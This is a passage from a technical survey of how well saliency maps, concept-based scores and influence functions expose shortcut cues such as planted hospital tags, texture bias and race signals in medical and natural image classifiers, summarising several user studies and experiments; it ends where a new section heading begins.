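The study covered three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five age groups, grading knee X-rays for arthritis from 0 to 4, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The researchers planted a cue in the training images of one class, such as the pre-puberty group for hands. The cue was the letters "MGH" (a hospital tag), a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The study used a small CNN and a ResNet-50.

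To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to other classes, and added the cue. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then moves to the cue's class $c$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class. If adding the tag changes 90 of 100 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for every class and all three cues were below 0.1. The study therefore provides little evidence about networks with scores in between, which use a cue only some of the time.

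### Comparing the saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared pairs of maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the sanity checks. Some comparisons used an ideal map, which highlights only the cue.

| Measure | Maps compared | A high value means that |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious network with the cue present, and the ideal map | the map shows the shortcut |
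| Unknown cue | Spurious and normal networks with the cue absent | cue-free images give no warning |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks with the cue present | a normal network looks spurious |
| False alarm (ideal) | Normal network with the cue present, and the ideal map | a normal network seems to use the cue |

These are the results for the tag:

| Task | Method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | False alarm (ideal) |
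|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
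| Dogs | Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The known-cue results are less encouraging when compared with the last column. On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad's maps were about as similar to the ideal map for spurious networks (0.49) as for normal ones (0.48). On the dogs, the plain gradient maps of normal networks were closer to the ideal map than those of spurious networks. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it, as the watermark experiments also suggested.

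Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the tag or the stripes when nobody suspects them, but by their own scale, only the results for guided backpropagation support this. They treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On images without the tag, the maps of spurious and normal networks were quite different for three of the four methods, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. Guided backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75.

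The difference may have nothing to do with the tag, though, because two networks trained on the same clean images from different random starting weights can also produce different maps. A similarity of 0.37 between a normal and a spurious network on the hand X-rays would be a clear warning if two normal networks scored 0.9, but it would mean nothing if they also scored 0.37. None of the four measures compares normal networks with each other, although the researchers trained five networks of each kind and could have done so.

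The engineer in the example also has only one network, and would have to notice something odd in its maps without a normal network's maps for comparison. The similarity scores do not establish the conclusion, though it may well be right.

Blur was harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. Its known-cue scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods. The size of this failure is uncertain, because an appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for similarity to the ideal map on blurred hand X-rays, under a different label.

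### Concepts and training images

For TCAV on the hand X-rays, the researchers tested concepts for the planted cues and for the parts a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints, wrist and forearm bones. They compared the concept scores of spurious and normal networks using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

When the test included the cue as a concept, the scores differed significantly for the tag and the stripes but not for blur. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When the test included only the anatomical concepts, it found no significant difference for any cue.

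This last result could have been different, because a network that relies on the tag might use the wrist less, and an unusually low wrist score could have been a warning. But a non-significant result does not prove that two distributions are the same, since a test on a small sample can miss a real difference.

Even methods that discover concepts may miss a cue that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues examined segmentation, the first step of one such method, ACE. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur. ACE would have trouble grouping the tags together if most of the segments containing a tag also contained something else.

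The study also tested a different kind of explanation, which ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. Influence functions estimate how the error on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ counted slightly more:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss (the error that training minimizes), $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them for a linear model they had trained to imitate each network.

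When a test image contained the cue, the cue also appeared in more of the top-ranked training images for a spurious network than for a normal one. This difference could help an engineer who knew about the tag but might mislead one who didn't, because the share of top-ranked images from the correct class also rose. Every tagged training image belongs to the pre-puberty group, so a list of tagged images looks like a list of well-chosen examples.

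### Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the similarity measures are too hard to interpret. They made two sets of artificial saliency maps for a simple task, one showing what an ideal method should show and the other showing random noise. The unknown-cue measure was nearly the same for both, at 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise.

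Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity of almost zero for two random images. The two teams presumably scaled their maps or set up SSIM differently. This is another reason not to read much into a score without a baseline from the same data.

Cardozo and colleagues train a second classifier to predict, from an explanation alone, whether a spurious or a normal network produced it. The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks not used in its training. For any type of explanation, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

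The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two groups of explanations are. It is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if their explanations never coincide. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

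They ran the test on dSprites and 3dshapes, two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes. The cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks, using 70 of each to train the second classifier and 30 of each to test it. The table gives the range of scores across the three cues for images that did not contain the cue.

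| Explanation | Dataset | Cue's class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | dSprites | 0.84–0.90 | 0.59–0.69 |
| | 3dshapes | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential training images | dSprites | 0.88–0.94 | 0.71–0.86 |
| | 3dshapes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Extracted concepts | dSprites | 0.62–0.65 | 0.58–0.65 |
| | 3dshapes | 0.53–0.65 | 0.56–0.64 |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier could almost always recognise a spurious network from a saliency map of a cue-free image, even if the image came from a class that never had the cue. Yet the unknown-cue measure for these maps was between 0.81 and 0.85, which is high similarity on the 2022 scale. Two maps can therefore have a high SSIM and still differ in a way that identifies the shortcut.

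The result shows that cue-free explanations can contain information about the shortcut, at least for simple shapes, but it is less helpful to the engineer. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing unusual in the 3dshapes maps, and their second classifier learned the difference from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted into spurious and normal ones. Someone who can train 70 networks to rely on a tag already suspects the tag, and could add it to some images and see whether the predictions change. It would be more useful to train the second classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on networks that rely on some other cue.

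### When the images contain the cue

The cue may be present in the images the engineer inspects. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) studied this situation in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, using chest X-rays and the diagnosis of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and in none of the negative ones, with the same proportions in training and testing. As the proportion rose, the AUROC rose too, almost reaching 1, so the worst networks had the best test results.

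They explained a ResNet-50's decisions with guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which produces counterfactual images. They also tested Attri-Net, a separate classifier that generates an attribution map for each disease and bases its predictions on those maps.

One of their two measures, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that rank in the top 10% of all pixels by attribution. If a tag covers 200 pixels and 150 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. A random map would score about 0.1. The other measure is the correlation between an image's maps with and without the cue. This correlation should be low if the cue changes the prediction.

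SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag, which fitted inside its image regions, but was poor at finding the vertical lines. Attri-Net was more consistent across the three cues. The gradient methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images had contained the cue. This agrees with the 2022 study, where guided backpropagation gave false alarms despite having the highest known-cue scores.

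Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify such shortcuts. This is compatible with the 2022 result for unknown cues, because their test was easier. They scored only images whose prediction changed when the cue was added or removed, and their program knew which pixels to check. An engineer would have to come across such an image, notice the bright patch and recognise it as a problem. The 2022 study did not test SHAP or LIME, so its saliency results apply only to the four gradient methods.

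### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings, and a dagger marks those the paper reports as statistically significant.

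| Explanation | Not warned: normal network | Not warned: spurious network | Warned: normal network | Warned: spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 3† | 4† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3† | 3 | 2† |
| Training images | 3† | 3† | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned.

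The ratings are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Without a warning or an explanation, participants rated both networks 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one, so the explanations may have raised some doubts. The training images lowered both ratings, which suggests general distrust. But a one-point difference may not mean much here, since participants who were warned but saw no explanation rated the spurious network one point higher than the normal one.

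A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found the cue. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants considered a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some participants in the 2022 experiment may similarly have noticed the cue and not minded it.

An earlier experiment had the same difficulty. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a CNN on birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. It classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and the saliency maps clearly highlighted them. In a related study, 54 participants rated dog-breed classifiers. They gave the network that relied on a spurious cue a median rating of 2 with plain gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. Most said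 the maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the network. They rejected a network trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Ordinary test images don't expose a shortcut in this way, because the network still classifies them correctly.

### Can people find the cue themselves?

Sixt and colleagues asked directly which features a network used. They generated images of two kinds of abstract animal, both built from blocks, that differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks were also related to the class, while the background and the posture were not. The researchers could change one feature at a time, so they knew which features mattered to the network. Changing only the colour flipped 7.1% of predictions, and changing only the shape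 flipped 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

The 240 participants judged whether each of five features was relevant to the network. A third saw concepts that a program had discovered by factorising the network's responses. Another third saw counterfactual images that gradually changed from one class to the other. The rest saw no explanation, only 50 images sorted by logit. Excluding participants who had misunderstood the task left 192 sets of answers.

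| Shown to participants | All features correct | Colour correct | Background correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered concepts | 32% | 32% | 19% |
| Sorted images only | 81% | 59% | 96% |
| Counterfactual images | 85% | 82% | 79% |

The first column of results is the average accuracy over the five features. Guessing would give 50%, so people did worse than chance with the discovered concepts. Many participants expected a relevant feature to appear as its own highlighted region. One dismissed the legs because the highlighting always covered the whole animal. The counterfactual images helped people find the colour, but some of the images also changed the background very slightly, and several participants took this as evidence that the background mattered.

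The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal responses back into images, so the results may not carry over to ordinary CNNs. The participants also had a list of five features to consider. An engineer who has never thought about hospital tags would have no such list and would probably do worse. Even so, the sorted images are an important comparison because they take almost no effort to produce, and an explanation that does no better adds little.

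Saliency maps did better in the husky-or-wolf test from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which CRAFT's developers later used. The classifier relied on the background, and participants studied 15 of its decisions in all. By the last session, those who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for those who had seen only photographs and predictions. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped, with about 78% each. Maps that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, without using the classifier, did not help (61%), so the benefit came from information about the classifier.

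This is the best evidence here that saliency maps can teach people a shortcut they haven't been told about. But the conditions were favourable, because the background was visible in every photograph and the researchers chose the examples so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. An accurate network makes far fewer mistakes, and photographs in which the animal and the background point to different answers would be rare. Participants could also predict the classifier's answers without seeing its rule as a fault.

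Colin and colleagues also found that methods with better deletion scores, a common measure of faithfulness, were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. The researchers suspect that saliency maps did not help with the fox photographs because the two species look alike in the highlighted areas.

People may also accept an explanation too readily. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that explain their own decisions, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Participants who saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map believed 72% of the correct predictions, but also 67% of the incorrect ones. In another task, participants saw maps for four possible answers and picked the correct one 71% of the time when the network's prediction was right, but only 26% when it was wrong, about as often as by guessing.

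HIVE planted no cues, and most of its participants had little experience with machine learning. Its results still matter for audits, because someone who suspects nothing in particular may treat a map as support for the prediction instead of looking for faults. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises some of HIVE's questions, but its objections concern classifiers that explain decisions by comparing images with stored examples, not Grad-CAM.

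### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent user studies have often measured whether people like or understand explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of a CNN's animal classifications. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with stored examples, received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. Respondents often chose explanations that matched the features they already considered important, such as a tiger's stripes. If the classifier had recognised tigers by the grass, respondents would probably have preferred other explanations to a map that accurately showed this.

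*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. Trust is an awkward goal for an audit, since a good explanation of a network that uses a shortcut should reduce it. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 online workers judged how well generated images matched what a ResNet-50 responded to. An existing dataset had labelled all five of the most active features for the class "dog sled" as spurious, so this was not a search for an unknown cue.

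*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) came closer to an audit. In six sessions, computer science students looked through the concepts of two kinds of interpretable model and marked the ones that seemed spurious. But the students knew they were looking for spurious concepts, and the models gave them the candidates to judge. The study was also very small.

The engineer's problem therefore remains largely unsolved. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) compares finding an unsuspected cue to searching for a needle in a haystack. Programs can narrow the search by picking out images with unusual explanations or internal responses, but a medically valid feature that the network rarely uses may also stand out this way. Often only a specialist who looks at the images can tell whether the feature is valid or spurious.

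## What if the cue has no place of its own in the image?

A watermark has its own pixels, but a cat's fur and outline occupy the same part of a photograph, and the brightness of an X-ray affects every pixel in it. A saliency map gives each pixel or region only one number, however many properties it has.

### One map for two classifiers

Suppose a cat fills four patches of a photograph, each containing fur and one ear or paw. A shape classifier adds 0.5 to the "cat" logit for each ear or paw in its proper position. A texture classifier adds 0.5 for each patch that contains fur, wherever the patch is.

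| Change to the photograph | Shape classifier | Texture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Grey covers the background | 2 | 2 |
| Grey covers one cat patch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Grey covers two cat patches | 1 | 1 |
| All four cat patches change places | 0 | 2 |
| Elephant skin replaces the fur | 2 | 0 |

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP use only a classifier's outputs on masked copies of the image. If the masked regions are these patches, the two classifiers agree on every masked copy, so each method produces the same map for both. The map is faithful, but more masking would not distinguish the classifiers. Moving the patches or replacing the fur would.

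With real networks, a pixel-level gradient map might highlight the outline more in one case and the fur inside it more in the other. But fur also has many edges, and Grad-CAM is too coarse to separate an outline from the fur next to it.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used edits like the last one in the table to test whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, from 16 categories. They kept only the pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images that each combined an object's shape with a texture. ResNet-50 classified a cat with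 elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%.

People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The table includes only answers that matched the image's shape or its texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
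| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A substantial share of answers matched neither, because many of the images were hard to recognise for people and networks alike.

The preference for texture depends on the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer predicted the class, and the network chose the shape 81% of the time. Ordinary photographs give a network less reason to learn overall shape. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 33 × 33 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, against 92.9% for the standard version. Small patches contain most of the information needed to classify these photographs, although the standard network may still use more.

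### Removing one property at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how the experiment was set up. Style transfer copied colours and bits of contour along with the texture. It also covered the white background with texture, which gave the texture class more of the picture. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports the objection about the background. As the researchers restored more of the white background, ResNet-50 favoured texture more.

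Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network might classify by texture when texture and shape conflict because the texture stands out, yet still classify ordinary photographs accurately without it. To test reliance, they took 800 photographs from 16 categories and suppressed one property at a time. Shuffling the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid disrupts overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape. A bilateral filter smooths fine surface detail but keeps strong edges, and greyscale conversion removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

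| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (a vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

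A pure texture classifier would have stayed accurate when the tiles were shuffled, but the ResNet-50 with basic training lost most of its accuracy. The tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one, so this network seems to rely on structures that fit in the larger tiles but not the smaller ones.

The edits removed more shape than texture, though. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in the images, while a bilateral filter nearly identical to the one in the comparison left 52% of the texture. This imbalance may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Shuffling also creates false edges between the tiles. The researchers acknowledge that their edits remove properties incompletely and can add artefacts.

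The older CNNs do usually classify these hybrid images by texture when it conflicts with shape, but CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training made the same architecture much less dependent on local detail, and the features a network relies on also vary with the type of image. ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images lost a lot of accuracy without texture, while those trained on most of the medical datasets depended heavily on colour. An auditor who sees a highlighted object therefore can't assume that the network used either its texture or its shape.

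### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied a cue that seems to be spread over the whole image. They trained CNNs to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. On three chest X-ray datasets, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 for new patients from the same dataset and 0.91 to 0.98 for patients from a different one.

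The researchers regard race as a social category, not a biological one, so it was unclear what the networks had detected. Obvious proxies predicted race far less accurately than the networks did, with an AUROC of 0.55 for body mass index, at most 0.61 for diagnoses, and at most 0.65 for a combination of age, sex, disease and body build.

Degrading the images did not isolate the cue either. Networks still predicted race well from images with only fine detail left, even when radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. When blurring removed the fine detail instead, performance dropped sharply only once the blur was severe. Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at about 0.95.

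The preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) tests which parts of an X-ray contain information about race. The researchers divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid and trained new networks to distinguish White patients from others. Leaving out any one square gave an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91. Using only one square gave 0.87 to 0.88 in the top row, 0.81 to 0.82 in the middle and 0.60 to 0.75 at the bottom. The information is widespread but not evenly distributed. Because these were new networks, the test doesn't show which parts the original network used.

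Gichoya and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to study the original network more directly. Five radiologists examined the maps, and the researchers covered the highlighted regions and ran the network again. The AUROC fell but remained at 0.67 or higher. The highlighted regions probably mattered to the network, although the masks themselves may have caused some of the drop. But the maps did not show what the network was responding to in those regions, and no region was consistently important. The researchers call the saliency results "non-contributory".

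Part of the evidence may have no location in the image. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to a count of its pixels in each shade of grey. Scrambling the pixels would not change these counts, yet a model built from decision trees predicted race from them with an AUROC of 0.77. The CNNs did much better than that, so the counts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

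*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that some of the signal may come from how hospitals take and process the images. In other kinds of scan, the cue can have a location. In the heart MRI scans studied in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Grad-CAM highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts, suggesting a specific explanation that the researchers could test. The networks remained accurate when the researchers removed the heart from the images, and did worse on images cropped tightly around it.

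A network trained to diagnose disease may also contain information about race without using it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) retrained only the final layer of a disease-detection CNN to predict race. The AUROC was 0.64 on the original dataset and 0.62 on a second one. On the second dataset, cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUROC for race to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Masking everything outside the lungs lowered it to 0.57, but also lowered the AUROC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. Neither method made much difference on the original dataset.

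### Planted changes, obvious and faint

Nobody knows what a correct saliency map for race would look like. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by adding the cue themselves. They randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so nothing in the original photographs could predict the labels. They then altered part of every photograph with a positive label by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network that is right more than 95% of the time on these photographs must be using the alteration.

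Random labels matter because planting a cue does not force a network to use it. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained for an earlier test, with birds in front of the sky and dogs in front of bamboo, could also recognise the animals without the backgrounds, so a map that highlighted the animals could have been right.

Their score is the share of all attribution that falls inside the altered region $F$:

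$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The score should be close to 100%, while a random map would score about 40% if the region covered 40% of the image. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 passed the 95% mark. The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on them, and none consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions covering 40% of the image. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although its absence identified the negative class.

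Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each alteration was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. A good method should highlight a faint cue as reliably as an obvious one if the network depends equally on both. SHAP gave the watermark more attribution as it became more visible. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. None of the methods reliably exposed the faint alterations, which people are most likely to miss on their own.

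Even this test works only when the cue occupies a limited region of the image. If a change in hue covered the whole photograph, every map would score 100%, including a random one. A perfect map would also look the same whether the patch was blurred or brightened. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train other networks to rely on known cues and check whether their chosen method highlights those cues before using it to explain the real network.

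### Naming a property without a place

Concept-based methods have an advantage here because a direction in activation space can represent "furry" or "dark" without specifying a location. For the two cat classifiers, the derivative along an accurate CAV for fur would be positive for the texture classifier and zero for the shape classifier.

Suitable example images are hard to find. Photographs of furry animals differ from random photographs in ears and paws as well as fur. Comparing shuffled tiles of fur with shuffled tiles of smooth surfaces would isolate the texture better. For the brightness of X-rays, one set could contain the original images and the other darkened copies. No such edit exists for race, and X-rays from two groups of patients may also differ in age, illness and machine settings. The CAV could reflect all of these differences.

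TCAV also requires someone to suspect the property first, and even then it can fail, as it did with blurred backgrounds. With CRP, nobody has to suspect the property beforehand, but a person still has to recognise what the example images share.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) uses StylEx to look for unnamed properties in medical images. StylEx trains an image generator to reproduce a dataset's images while keeping the classifier's output for each one about the same. A program then turns each of the generator's internal settings up and down and keeps those that change the classifier's output most. Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists compares the edited images and discusses what changed.

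For a classifier that detects abnormal chest X-rays, one of these properties was the exposure of the whole image, which a map of locations cannot show. (The paper is inconsistent about whether darker or lighter images raised the score.) The panel suspected that the cue came from portable X-ray machines, whose images vary more in exposure and often show sicker patients.

For a classifier that predicted race, more conspicuous bones raised the probability of "Black", while larger upper lungs and a higher collarbone lowered it. The panel had expected a higher collarbone to raise the probability, because the collarbone appears higher in bedside X-rays, which they thought would be more common among Black patients. They suggested that the dataset's unusual mix of patients might explain the result.

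StylEx needs a lot of data and computing power, and it works best on standardised images such as X-rays. Experts could not always describe the changes it produced, even when they could see them.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ. Applied to a vision transformer's predictions of race, it pointed to differences in how the images had been taken rather than in anatomy. But on a benchmark of 57 pairs of image sets with known differences, its top answer scored only 47% overall and 23% on the hardest pairs.

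## When do concept scores name a cue the network does not use?

A concept is readable if a simple classifier, called a linear probe, can tell from a layer's responses whether the concept is in the image. It is used if the prediction depends on it. A CNN's early layers retain much of what is in an image, so many readable concepts may have no effect on the prediction. *ICON decomposition* cites work in which erasing a readable property from a network's responses often left the predictions unchanged. Even so, some researchers take a probe's accuracy as a measure of the concept's importance.

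TCAV was meant to close this gap by using the gradient of the logit, but it does so only if the CAV represents the concept and nothing else. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier has a layer with two units, one for irregular dark patches and one for rulers, and its melanoma logit depends only on the first. Doctors tend to measure suspicious spots, so images with rulers give average responses of (0.6, 1) and images without them (0.2, 0). If the CAV is the difference of these means, it is (0.4, 1). The gradient is (1, 0), so the derivative along the CAV is positive for every image, and "ruler" gets the highest possible TCAV score although the classifier does not use rulers. If both sets of images had contained equally suspicious spots, the CAV would have been (0, 1) and the derivative zero.

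### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can perform using only what accompanies a concept. They used a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each object, they trained a standard probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then ran this probe on more photographs without the object until it had wrongly detected the object in 50 of them. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary photographs without the object, so none of the photographs used to train the second "horse" probe contained a horse.

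On new photographs, half of which contained the object, the standard probes were right 81% of the time and the second probes 74%. The two CAVs for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

The researchers conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The experiment does show that high accuracy does not prove that a CAV represents its concept. But some of the overlap results from using the standard probe to select the false positives. Even if the probe's direction represented only horses, its false positives would lie further along that direction than other photographs, and a second probe trained on them would tend to recover it.

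For a more direct test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out of the test photographs and placed them on random backgrounds. They call a probe's accuracy on these pictures its hard accuracy. They also measured a segmentation score, the share of the probe's positive attribution that falls inside the object's outline. The table compares three ways of making a CAV.

| CAV made from | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
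|---|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| A difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Outlines of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

The first two kinds of CAV did little better than guessing once the background no longer helped. Cut-out objects also look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop, but the CAVs made from outlines lost only about four points on the same pictures. Synthetic images made to activate the "car" CAV showed roads and vegetation. Saliency maps of the "building" CAV often highlighted an upper corner of the photograph, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

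A difference of means resists noise unrelated to the concept, but it did no better here. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show a pasture, the one without a pasture barely changes the average. A classifier can learn more from such exceptions, and its accuracy improved with more training images. Giving each feature map one weight, regardless of position, also slightly raised the hard accuracy of all three kinds of CAV.

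The third proposed measure, augmentation robustness, checks whether a CAV is unaffected by changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the photograph or removing its colour:

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the layer's responses to photograph $i$. This measure is hard to interpret by itself. In a layer with 100,000 responses, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given change and would score about 0.997, higher than most of the CAVs in the study.

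Imperfect CAVs can still be informative. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, TCAV scores for "dog" averaged about 0.7 for the dog breeds and were close to 0.5 for most other classes. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out.

### Other example images, other layers

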